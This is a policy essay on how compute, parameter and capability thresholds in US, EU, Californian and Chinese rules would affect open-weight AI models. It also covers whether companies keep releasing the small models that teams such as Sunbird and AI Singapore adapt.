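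The AI Diffusion Rule, the export rule that the Brookings essay discusses, also set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the rule's control on weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The control covered only closed models, and *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, a summary by the law firm Akin, states that it did not apply to weights freely available to the public. The rule also left out closed models less powerful than the best open ones, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

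A company could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its weights, so the rule is poor evidence that the US government was restricting open models. The Brookings essay's concern about tightening control over model-sharing is better read as a prediction about later rules. Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule, and just before that deadline the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

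Several bills in Congress would go further. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, also set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would prohibit deployment of a covered model, explicitly including open-source release, unless the developer joined a federal testing programme. The developer would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but could still publish the model if it complied.

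Three more recent proposals would let the government block a dangerous model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.
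- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

All three proposals target frontier or advanced AI, but those terms don't make clear which open models would be covered. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), gives no compute figure or other numerical test. Hashim and colleagues explain what would happen to a covered model, but not how the bills would identify one.

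The July version of the FRONTIER Act combined compute with the developer's revenue and spending, and an official could raise those thresholds by rule, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Emergency orders depended on a separate test of danger. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment if a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

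For open models, the timing of these powers matters more than their strength. A government that must approve a release can stop the weights from getting out, but an emergency order issued a week after publication is too late to do that.

MIRI's draft treaty has by far the lowest ceiling. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a coalition led by the United States and China would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Runs below 10²² would need no approval. Because the treaty limits training, it would prevent new closed models above the ceiling as well as open ones. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI applications. Since the ban applies to new training, models people have already downloaded, such as Qwen3-8B, would not become illegal merely because their training exceeded the limit.

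### How much compute commonly adapted models used

The table compares models that local teams adapt, and a few larger open models, with each of the four compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues take the compute figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from the research group Epoch AI. The other figures come from the standard formula, using the developers' own token counts where available. For example, Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion.

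| Model | Parameters (billions) | Estimated FLOP | Over 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | Over 10²⁴ (MIRI ban) | Over 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | Over 10²⁶ (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | 1.2 × 10²² | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 8.4 × 10²² | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gemma 4 E2B | About 2 active | 1.7 × 10²³ (assumed tokens) | Yes | No | No | No |
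| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 4.3 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 7 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ (assumed tokens) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
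| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The table assumes token counts for the two newer small models that Sunbird has adapted, because neither Alibaba nor Google appears to have published them. It uses 36 trillion for Qwen3.5-9B, as for Qwen 3, and 14 trillion for Gemma 4 E2B, as for Gemma 3 27B. The answers don't depend much on these guesses. A 9-billion-parameter model passes 10²⁴ FLOP at about 19 trillion tokens, roughly half of what Alibaba used for the previous generation. Gemma 4 E2B, with 2 billion active parameters, would need about 83 trillion. Its answer for 10²³ is less certain, because it would fall below that threshold if it was trained on fewer than about 8 trillion tokens.

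A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP catches none of the models in the table. Alibaba could have trained Qwen3-8B for 55 times as long without reaching it, and Llama 3.1 405B would have needed more than twice the compute it used. Most large open models released since that model use only a small part of the network for each token, which keeps their training compute down. A developer training on 40 trillion tokens would need more than 400 billion active parameters to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit at that level would probably catch very few open models of any size today, so it would do little to harm developing countries or to restrict open weights.

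A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP catches only one model in the table, Meta's flagship Llama 3.1 405B. This is the strongest support for the claim that a frontier limit would leave small models alone. Mid-sized models are not far below the threshold, though. Llama 3.1 70B, which Typhoon 2 and Latam-GPT use as a base, took more than 60% of that much compute to train.

A limit at 10²⁴ catches Qwen3-8B but not Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, because Alibaba used more than twice as many training tokens. It also catches both of the Qwen 3 models that Sunbird adapted for Sunflower. Under MIRI's ban, a developer with approval could still train a new 8-billion-parameter model on up to about 21 trillion tokens, or a 32-billion-parameter one on up to about 5 trillion. Both amounts are less than Alibaba now uses for models of those sizes.

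A compute line between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP is awkward to set because training compute does not follow parameter count in that range. Qwen3-32B took more compute to train than DeepSeek-R1, which has about twenty times as many parameters. It also took more than the flagship Qwen3 model, which has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token and took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A line low enough to catch DeepSeek-R1 would therefore also catch Qwen3-32B, the base of the larger Sunflower model. A higher line could catch Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 405B while missing both DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 flagship.

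A threshold of 100 billion total parameters would separate these models much better. It would catch DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.1 405B and miss every other model in the table. India's Sarvam-105B would also be just over the threshold, though it is much smaller than the leading flagship models. Developers could easily avoid a size limit, for example by training a 95-billion-parameter model for longer.

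A capability threshold is harder to apply to the models in the table because no single standard test exists and evaluators mostly concentrate on flagships. The AI Security Institute estimates that leading open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months in cyber capabilities, which suggests that a serious test could soon catch some open flagships. A general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters would most likely fall below the threshold today, but that is a judgement about current small models, and a compute figure cannot confirm it.

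These estimates are approximate because the formula leaves out some of the compute used after the main training run, and regulators do not all agree on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. These additions would have to be enormous to push most of the small models over the 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ threshold. They matter more for models already close to a threshold, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which is near 10²⁴.

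### Whether a limit follows a model into its fine-tuned versions

Adapting a small model does not push it over a high compute threshold, because the extra training is tiny compared with the original run. Even a national project would have to train Llama 3.1 70B on nearly 9 trillion more tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Compressing a model to run on a laptop does not change its training compute or, usually, its number of parameters.

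The harder case is a model fine-tuned from one that is already above the threshold. If regulators count the original training as well as the fine-tuning, even an hour of fine-tuning produces another model above the threshold, and the person who did it might owe the same duties as the company that spent millions on the original.

The EU avoids this with a one-third rule. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Qwen3-14B, that would mean training it on about 12 trillion more tokens. A team adding a billion tokens of Ugandan languages would use one twelve-thousandth of that. A team that exceeded the threshold would only have to document its own modification.

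According to the law firm Freshfields, if a team cannot estimate how much compute the original model used, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. A big adaptation project could reach the lower threshold, which takes about 400 billion extra tokens with a 14-billion-parameter model or about 80 billion with a 70-billion-parameter model. A few national projects might work on that scale, but hardly any local start-ups would. Teams can often make a rough estimate of the original compute from the model's size and age, and in those cases the fallback does not apply.

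The AI Act could in principle apply to a Ugandan team, since it covers developers anywhere who place a model on the EU market, and uploading one to a public site can count. In practice, the one-third rule should exempt nearly all such teams.

California's *SB 53* counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. By that rule, any fine-tuned copy of a 10²⁶ model would also be a frontier model. But someone who only fine-tunes a downloaded model should not count as a frontier developer, because the law defines that term by the computing power the person has used or intends to use. The law also places its main duties on large developers.

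California had earlier considered a much more demanding rule in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result counted as a derivative, and the original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the original nor the derivative would cause critical harm.

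SB 1047 would have placed no regulatory burden on local teams, and it would not have covered any of the models they commonly adapt. But the original developer of a covered open model would have had to plan for what others might do with the weights, including removing the safeguards, and a cautious company might have decided not to publish the weights at all. In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security.

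## China's draft export controls on large-model weights

Chinese law may now matter more than Californian or European law to a team choosing a base model, because most new derivative models start from Alibaba's Qwen. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the largest and most capable models. The draft would require developers to get a licence before sending such a model's weights abroad, whereas Western rules mostly require tests or reports above a threshold. This makes the draft the closest real example of a limit on releasing frontier model weights.

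As written, the draft would hardly affect small and mid-sized models, which fall far below its numerical thresholds. The commerce ministry has promised near-immediate approval for open releases of the models the draft covers. The main uncertainty is whether the ministry would keep approving them.

### The talks before the draft

China has had good reasons to let its companies give models away. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that China cannot accumulate hardware the way the United States does, so it releases models and lets developers around the world improve them. This partly offsets the effect of American chip controls. Open models may also help Chinese chipmakers compete with Nvidia, whose CUDA software ties many developers to its chips.

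Officials began to reconsider in the summer of 2026. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the commerce ministry led closed-door talks from June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The only written scheme known at that point was an unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that one option was to bar the public release of the most advanced models.

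The ministry seems to have worried mainly about losing technology to the West. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes consultations on how to stop Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups. Regulators discussed limiting foreign downloads of weights but intended to let overseas customers keep using the models as a service. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* finds it unlikely that the motive was a fear of open models helping dissidents organise, which people often suggest, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach many Chinese people online without the state noticing.

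The October draft is milder than the harshest of these options. It still treats the top models differently from the rest, but it does not restrict hosted services.

### Three ways to become a restricted model

The ministries published the proposal as Announcement No. 48 (Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 17 concern solar panels and biomedicine.

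An annex lists the technologies one by one. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the AI items, gives three tests for a restricted large model. A model needs to meet only one of them:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capability is at a world-leading level, which a note in the annex defines as a place in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

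The first test uses the same threshold as California's SB 53. The second is unusual because few governments have based a limit on parameter count. Its threshold of 2 trillion parameters is about three times the size of DeepSeek-R1. The third depends on how a model ranks against others, so a model could need a licence in the week it comes out and fall outside the test six months later, once ten better models have appeared. A developer could avoid the rank test by waiting, but the model would then be less valuable to everyone.

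The large-model item has the number 266504X. An earlier version of the catalogue, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the format (CSET, 2025). The first two digits give the year, the next two the industry, and the last two the item's place in the sequence. The letter X marks a restricted technology, which companies may export with a licence, and J marks a prohibited one, which they may not export at all. Of the 40 proposed additions, 26 are restricted and 14 prohibited.

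One of the prohibited items also covers large models, specifically those trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes core data as sensitive national data. Token Runner reports no minimum size for this item, so in principle it could apply to a model much smaller than the restricted ones. A company seems unlikely to put state secrets into a general-purpose model it meant to publish, but a Chinese developer training a small model on government or medical records would have to check whether the prohibition applies.

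### Publishing weights under the draft

The commerce ministry explained the rules in a set of questions and answers, which Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reprints. For the ministry, the central question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. That produces different answers for different ways of supplying the same model:

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
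|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Light deployment on a user's device | Outside the controls on model exports |
| The company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar easing available |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Installation on a customer's servers abroad | Licence required |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

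The ministry treats open-sourcing as a technology export, so publishing a restricted model's weights would require a licence even without a specific foreign recipient. It says the licence would be automatic and that companies could "basically" export as soon as they had reported. The spokesperson did not say how many days the process might take, what documents companies would need, or on what grounds the ministry could refuse. Even if the licence is called automatic, the procedure could give officials time to examine a model and contact the company before its release.

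The exclusion for public technology protects work already under way. A team in Uganda that has downloaded Qwen 3 can keep using, changing and sharing it. The team's fine-tuned versions should not count as Chinese exports either, since the team and its copy are both outside China.

The exclusion for light on-device use is potentially just as important to local developers, but it is less clear. The ministry mentions companies that use a restricted large model to provide lightweight deployment on local devices, which could describe a compressed model inside a phone app. It might also describe a small downloadable model that a company made with the help of a restricted one, but the ministry does not address that case in its answer. If the exclusion did not cover such a model, the model would presumably still fall outside the controls because it would meet none of the three tests.

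The draft controls are a bigger concern for governments that want a powerful private system. Suppose a health ministry in Kenya asks a Chinese company to install an unpublished flagship model on the ministry's own servers, so that patient records never leave the building. The company would need an ordinary licence. It could use the easier procedure if it ran the model on its own cloud in another country, but the ministry would then lose much of the control it wanted.

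### Testing four models

Moonshot's Kimi K3, the easiest case, has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the size threshold. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks in July, so it would also have met the rank test at its release. But it may well have failed the compute test. If Moonshot trained K3 on 40 trillion tokens, the model would have needed to use about 15% of its parameters for each token to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Large models of this type usually use less, such as the Qwen 3 flagship, which uses about 9%.

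It is harder to tell whether the controls would cover a DeepSeek flagship. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, puts the company among the developers moving to trillion-parameter models, but one trillion parameters is only half the size threshold. If the model used 40 billion of them per token and DeepSeek trained it on 30 trillion tokens, training would take 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 7% of the compute threshold. Whether the controls covered it would then depend on its rank. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was one of the strongest models in the world when DeepSeek released it in January 2025. It would probably have been in the top ten, despite having a third of the threshold's parameters and needing a twenty-fifth of the threshold's compute.

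The other two examples are Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, because local teams adapt models of about these sizes. Both are already public, so the table shows what would happen to a new model with the same size, training and relative performance.

| Model | Share of size threshold | Share of compute threshold | In the global top ten? | Licence needed for a new model like it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 140% | Unknown, probably under 100% | Yes, in July 2026 | Yes |
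| DeepSeek flagship | Around 50% at a trillion parameters | About 7% in the example above | Likely at release | Probably |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.6% | 7% | No | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 1.8% | No | No |

Neither Qwen model is close to the compute or ranking threshold. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP with a 32-billion-parameter model, Alibaba would have to train it on about 520 trillion tokens, more than fourteen times as many as it used for Qwen 3. Rank is harder to judge exactly, but a model of either size would have to beat nearly every flagship model in the world to enter a general top ten.

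The tests would therefore treat models in the same family differently. Alibaba's flagship Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Eastmoney's *模型参数越来越大 国产算力如何适配？* (2026), so Alibaba would need a licence to publish the weights of a new model that size, but not those of a new 9-billion-parameter Qwen. Supporters of a frontier limit say a well-designed rule would make exactly this distinction.

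### Ranking by ability or by popularity

The rank test is the least predictable of the three, because it depends on which rankings officials accept. A general benchmark would cover flagship models, but quite small models can do well on public leaderboards for speech recognition, translation and reading scanned documents. If officials counted any mainstream evaluation, a small speech model that led its field might need a licence, and speech models are among those local teams most want. The word "large" in the item's name suggests that the ministries do not intend this. They could remove the doubt by naming the evaluations that count.

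Token Runner's account of the annex mentions only evaluations as evidence that a model is world-leading. If the ministries also accepted rankings by call volume, the number of requests that users send to a model, they could restrict a model because it was cheap and popular, even if it was not especially powerful. Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter model, for example, quickly became one of the busiest open models on OpenRouter, though it has less than a sixth of the parameters in the size test.

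This kind of count would mostly miss small models that people run on their own machines, because nobody can count requests that never leave a laptop. Downloads would be a much worse measure, because a global top ten could include several models too weak to worry anyone. A usage test would make most sense for tracking commercially important technology and would be a poor way to find dangerous models.

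### What companies did next

One part of the proposal took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, and they must do so until the revised catalogue comes into force. The requirement applies to transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, cases where a foreign owner takes control of the technology, and anything else the ministry specifies. It also covers exports already under way. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

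The form has fields for the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected value of the export. These fit poorly with an open release, which anyone in the world can download for free. Even so, the Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. MiniMax evidently thought that the duty to register could cover an open release. Registering took the company a week at most and did not stop it from planning one.

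Moonshot also kept publishing weights, releasing those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). By early December, K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on one independent index, so it is the sort of model the draft is about.

These releases show that the announcement did not deter companies from publishing weights. They are weaker evidence about the final rules, because registration is not a licence and the ministry has not yet had to approve or refuse anything. Companies may even have hurried their releases, since weights published before the catalogue changes will stay outside it.

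The public had until 15 November to comment. The announcement gives no date for a final catalogue, and Token Runner found neither an amended draft nor a final text on the ministry's pages on 28 October. The thresholds could still change before the rules take effect.

### Whether China could close its open models

The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country, and it expects the vast majority of AI technologies to remain free to export. It also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated, which would matter a good deal for a fixed threshold such as 2 trillion parameters. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times say companies can still export restricted technology if they follow the procedure.

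Others focus on the power the procedure gives Beijing. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, though it is not doing so now. CNAS describes the draft as a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as China's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to its security and its competition with Washington.

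The text is consistent with both the ministry's account of how it intends to use the controls and its critics' account of what it could do with them. Before October, a Chinese company had no specific export licence to apply for when publishing a flagship model. Once the catalogue takes effect, officials could slow or refuse a release by withdrawing the automatic procedure, without a new law. They could do so for one company, or for a few months during a trade dispute.

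The ministry would have less direct control over small models. It could not refuse a licence for a new 8-billion-parameter Qwen, because Alibaba would not need one, so it would first have to revise the catalogue. The commerce ministry and other departments draw up the catalogue themselves and have revised it several times since 2001, so this would not be very difficult, but it would be public and probably slower than refusing a licence. China would also lose the foreign developers who improve its models, in order to protect technology well behind its best.

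A refusal would first affect the large models that developers in developing countries use through hosted services. Those developers could still send requests to Moonshot or DeepSeek, because the draft does not restrict APIs, but without independent hosts they would have to send their data to the model's maker.

Lawfare compares open weights with the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build telephone and internet networks in poorer countries. Ethiopia came to depend on one Chinese supplier, and needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain its bargaining position. The comparison works better for future models than for present ones, because a downloaded model, unlike a telephone network, doesn't need parts or maintenance from whoever built it. A team that loses access to new Chinese releases can keep using the old model or switch to Google's, as Sunbird has partly done.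 Gradient Flow similarly advises businesses to keep a backup provider and stop assuming that every Chinese model will have downloadable weights.

Developing countries may also get better terms than others. The ministry says it supports AI capacity-building in the Global South and offers extra help with exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. That could make it easier for a member's health ministry to have a restricted model installed on its own servers. It would also let China grant or withhold technology according to a country's diplomatic choices, which is impossible with an open release because everyone gets the same file.

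## Whether developers would keep releasing small models

A limit that exempts small models helps local teams only if companies keep publishing them, and no frontier law requires them to. Google and Alibaba have published small models for years while keeping their best ones closed, so a company that closes its flagship may still release small models. Meta, however, stopped releasing small general-purpose models even before it closed its flagship.

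Local teams rarely train base models themselves, and many governments don't either. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, analyses a CNAS index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. The index includes 50 language-model projects. Of the 40 that disclose how they got their model, 23 adapted an existing base model, at least in part. Some used several, and of the 36 recorded uses, 14 were of Meta's Llama, 7 of Mistral's models, 6 of Google's Gemma and 5 of Alibaba's Qwen. These four companies therefore supplied most of the base models, though many of the projects are in rich countries and the data stop in January 2026.

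### Why companies give small models away

Of developers' reasons for releasing small models, selling cloud services is the most likely to remain if frontier releases are limited. AI Singapore, the national programme that develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, trained one version from Gemma 3 on Google Cloud. Much of Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, which describes the project, advertises the cloud service. Alibaba Cloud gave technical support for a later version based on Qwen, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). A company that gives away a 27-billion-parameter model can charge for the computing needed to adapt and run it, whether or not it also releases the weights of its flagship model.

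Nvidia has a similar reason to release models, because running open models requires chips. *Sovereign AI* (Vota, 2026) calls its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the loudest advocate of countries building their own AI, and regards the campaign as a way to sell GPUs. *Cassava Brings Nvidia's Open AI Models to Businesses Across Africa* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that Cassava Technologies now offers some of Nvidia's own models to African businesses through an API, along with managed computing. These models are not always a good substitute for Qwen or Gemma, though. Nvidia lists only English, four other European languages and Japanese for its 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

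Companies also publish models to attract developers, who write tools for a model family, find its faults and try out techniques that the company can copy. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used Llama derivatives for safety research. Small models may attract more of this work than flagship models, since more people can run them.

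The effect on developers' reputations is harder to predict. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* attributes the influence of Chinese open models mainly to their being the smartest available. A company that must keep its flagship closed can't use it to compete for that position. But if its rivals faced the same limit, they would all compete to publish the best model below the threshold, which might even improve the models that local teams use.

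Developers' main commercial reason to stop releasing small models is that a good free model competes with their own cheap paid ones. Upadhyay and colleagues say Meta reported no measurable loss of API revenue from releasing Llama, but this is weak evidence because Meta had very little API revenue to lose.

### Google, Alibaba and Meta

Google has never published the weights of its Gemini models. It released the weights of the first Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, in February 2024, about eleven weeks after announcing Gemini. Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, followed in March 2025, about three months after Gemini 2.0. Google has since published Gemma 4 under a looser licence. According to Sunbird AI, Gemma 4 has the standard Apache 2.0 licence, while Gemma 3 came with Google's own terms, which prohibit certain uses.

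This is the best evidence that a company can keep its flagship model closed and still supply local teams. But Google doesn't release the weights of any very large model. Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4, according to *從南方包圍美國AI* in the newsletter tianjiancmp. The article quotes Tze Jin Shee, a machine-learning specialist at a Malaysian consultancy, who wants bigger models than Western developers currently publish. If every company behaved like Google, Sunbird could continue much as it does now, but Shee's firm would have to use hosted closed models for its hardest work.

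Alibaba has released weights more freely. It kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max closed that September, but between those releases it published Qwen 3 in sizes from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. All of the open Qwen 3 models used the Apache 2.0 licence, whereas two sizes of Qwen 2.5 had more restrictive terms. In 2026 it published Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters, among others, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. Alibaba released the Max models and the smaller open ones on separate schedules, so there was no regular delay between them.

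Alibaba may now be keeping more of its models closed. Consensusdrift says the company is signalling a more closed approach, and tianjiancmp reports that its newest Qwen models require a subscription. Neither gives a date after which Alibaba would stop releasing small models. If Alibaba withheld only its top models, a team that adapts a 9-billion-parameter model would suffer little direct harm. The harm would be much greater if Alibaba also reserved its best small models for paying customers.

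Meta has cut back the most on releasing small models. After publishing Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it released versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters that September and a new 70-billion one in December. The smaller of the two Llama 4 models it published in April 2025 had 109 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits per weight, that takes about 55 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. By the start of 2026, Meta was no longer updating or supporting Llama, according to Interconnects, although Llama was still the most downloaded Western model family. Meta did publish some specialised models in the meantime, including a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages in November 2025. The recogniser is valuable to local teams, but it can't replace a general-purpose base model.

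In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, with no smaller open version. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said internal reviews had covered biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and the risk of losing control of the model. Before Meta added safeguards, the model's biological and chemical capabilities had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold. Wang said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", according to consensusdrift. His worry is reasonable because people can easily strip safeguards from published weights.

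Wang's explanation does not account for the missing small models, because Meta had stopped releasing them more than a year earlier, and the dangers found in Muse Spark would not necessarily appear in a model with 3 billion parameters. Meta may have stopped because it sells neither cloud computing nor chips, so it has less to gain from other people adapting its models. This fits the pattern among the three companies compared, but with so few it is only a guess.

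These companies are also a biased sample, because all three were already known for publishing models. A company can decide to publish nothing at any size. OpenAI published no language model weights between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025, and Anthropic keeps every Claude model closed. Compulsory closure also differs from voluntary closure. Google can choose the mix of open and closed models that suits it best, but a company whose strategy depends on an open flagship might lose interest in open models altogether if it had to close that flagship.

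### Sunflower's move from Qwen to Gemma

A team that loses its supplier can adapt another company's model. Sunbird in Uganda has now worked with both Qwen and Gemma, though it has not dropped Qwen.

Sunbird originally chose Qwen 3 for its performance. Its developers had also tested tools from Meta and Google but found that Qwen had better understanding, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). China Media Project suggests that low cost mattered too. Sunbird later tried Gemma mainly because it runs on phones and handles speech.

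Training the first Sunflower models took little computing. Akera and colleagues report that continued pretraining took about 8 hours on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs for the 32-billion-parameter model and 6 hours on four for the 14-billion-parameter model. The total, 88 GPU-hours, would cost about $260 to $1,060 at $3 to $12 per GPU-hour. These figures exclude failed experiments and the later stages of training.

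Gathering the data was much harder. The team transcribed more than 500 hours of talk radio and had about 750 million characters of text after removing duplicates. To test the models, it had professional translators put 100 English sentences into 31 languages. The Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre funded the work.

Sunbird could reuse the text, recordings and tests with Gemma, but it had to repeat the training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of one network, and those adjustments don't work in another company's network, which has a different structure. For the Gemma version, Sunbird began with continued pretraining on text in African languages. It then trained the model to transcribe speech, followed by a mixture of text and audio tasks, and finished with reinforcement learning that rewarded good translations and responses. Munga says training one of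 the smaller Gemma models costs about the same as training Qwen 3, but there is no published total for the project.

Sunbird AI adapted Qwen3.5-9B to 67 African languages, using continued pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Both new models are previews, and Sunbird advises against relying on them in finished products. It therefore does not yet have a ready replacement for its first supplier's models.

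Sunbird tested both on the same sentences using chrF, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the characters in a translation match a reference. The Qwen version did better in nearly every language. It scored 0.565 in Luganda and 0.486 in Acholi, compared with 0.474 and 0.352 for the Gemma version. The Qwen model is much bigger, so the scores show that a team switching to a model small enough for a phone may have to accept worse translations. Because of the size difference, they don't show which company makes the better base model.

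### SEA-LION's many bases

AI Singapore has changed base models more often than Sunbird, and has had much more money to do so. Singapore is rich, but AI Singapore's models serve several poorer neighbours, and its experience is unusually well documented.

| Version | Date | Base | Main adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2023 | None | Trained from scratch, with 3 and 7 billion parameters |
| v2 | 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Continued pretraining on 48 billion tokens |
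| v3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B | Continued pretraining and instruction tuning |
| v4 | August 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | Continued pretraining on 500 billion tokens, then instruction tuning |
| v4 | November 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 100 billion further tokens and instruction tuning |
| v4 | February 2026 | Apertus 8B | Tuning on 6.4 million instruction examples |
| v4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 E2B | Distillation from stronger models |

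AI Singapore first trained its own model from scratch because existing models had been trained on so little Southeast Asian text. Such text made up 13% of the first SEA-LION's training data but only 0.5% of Llama 2's, according to Computer Weekly. AI Singapore stopped training from scratch after one version. Even with government funding, it could evidently get further by adding regional data to a strong foreign model.

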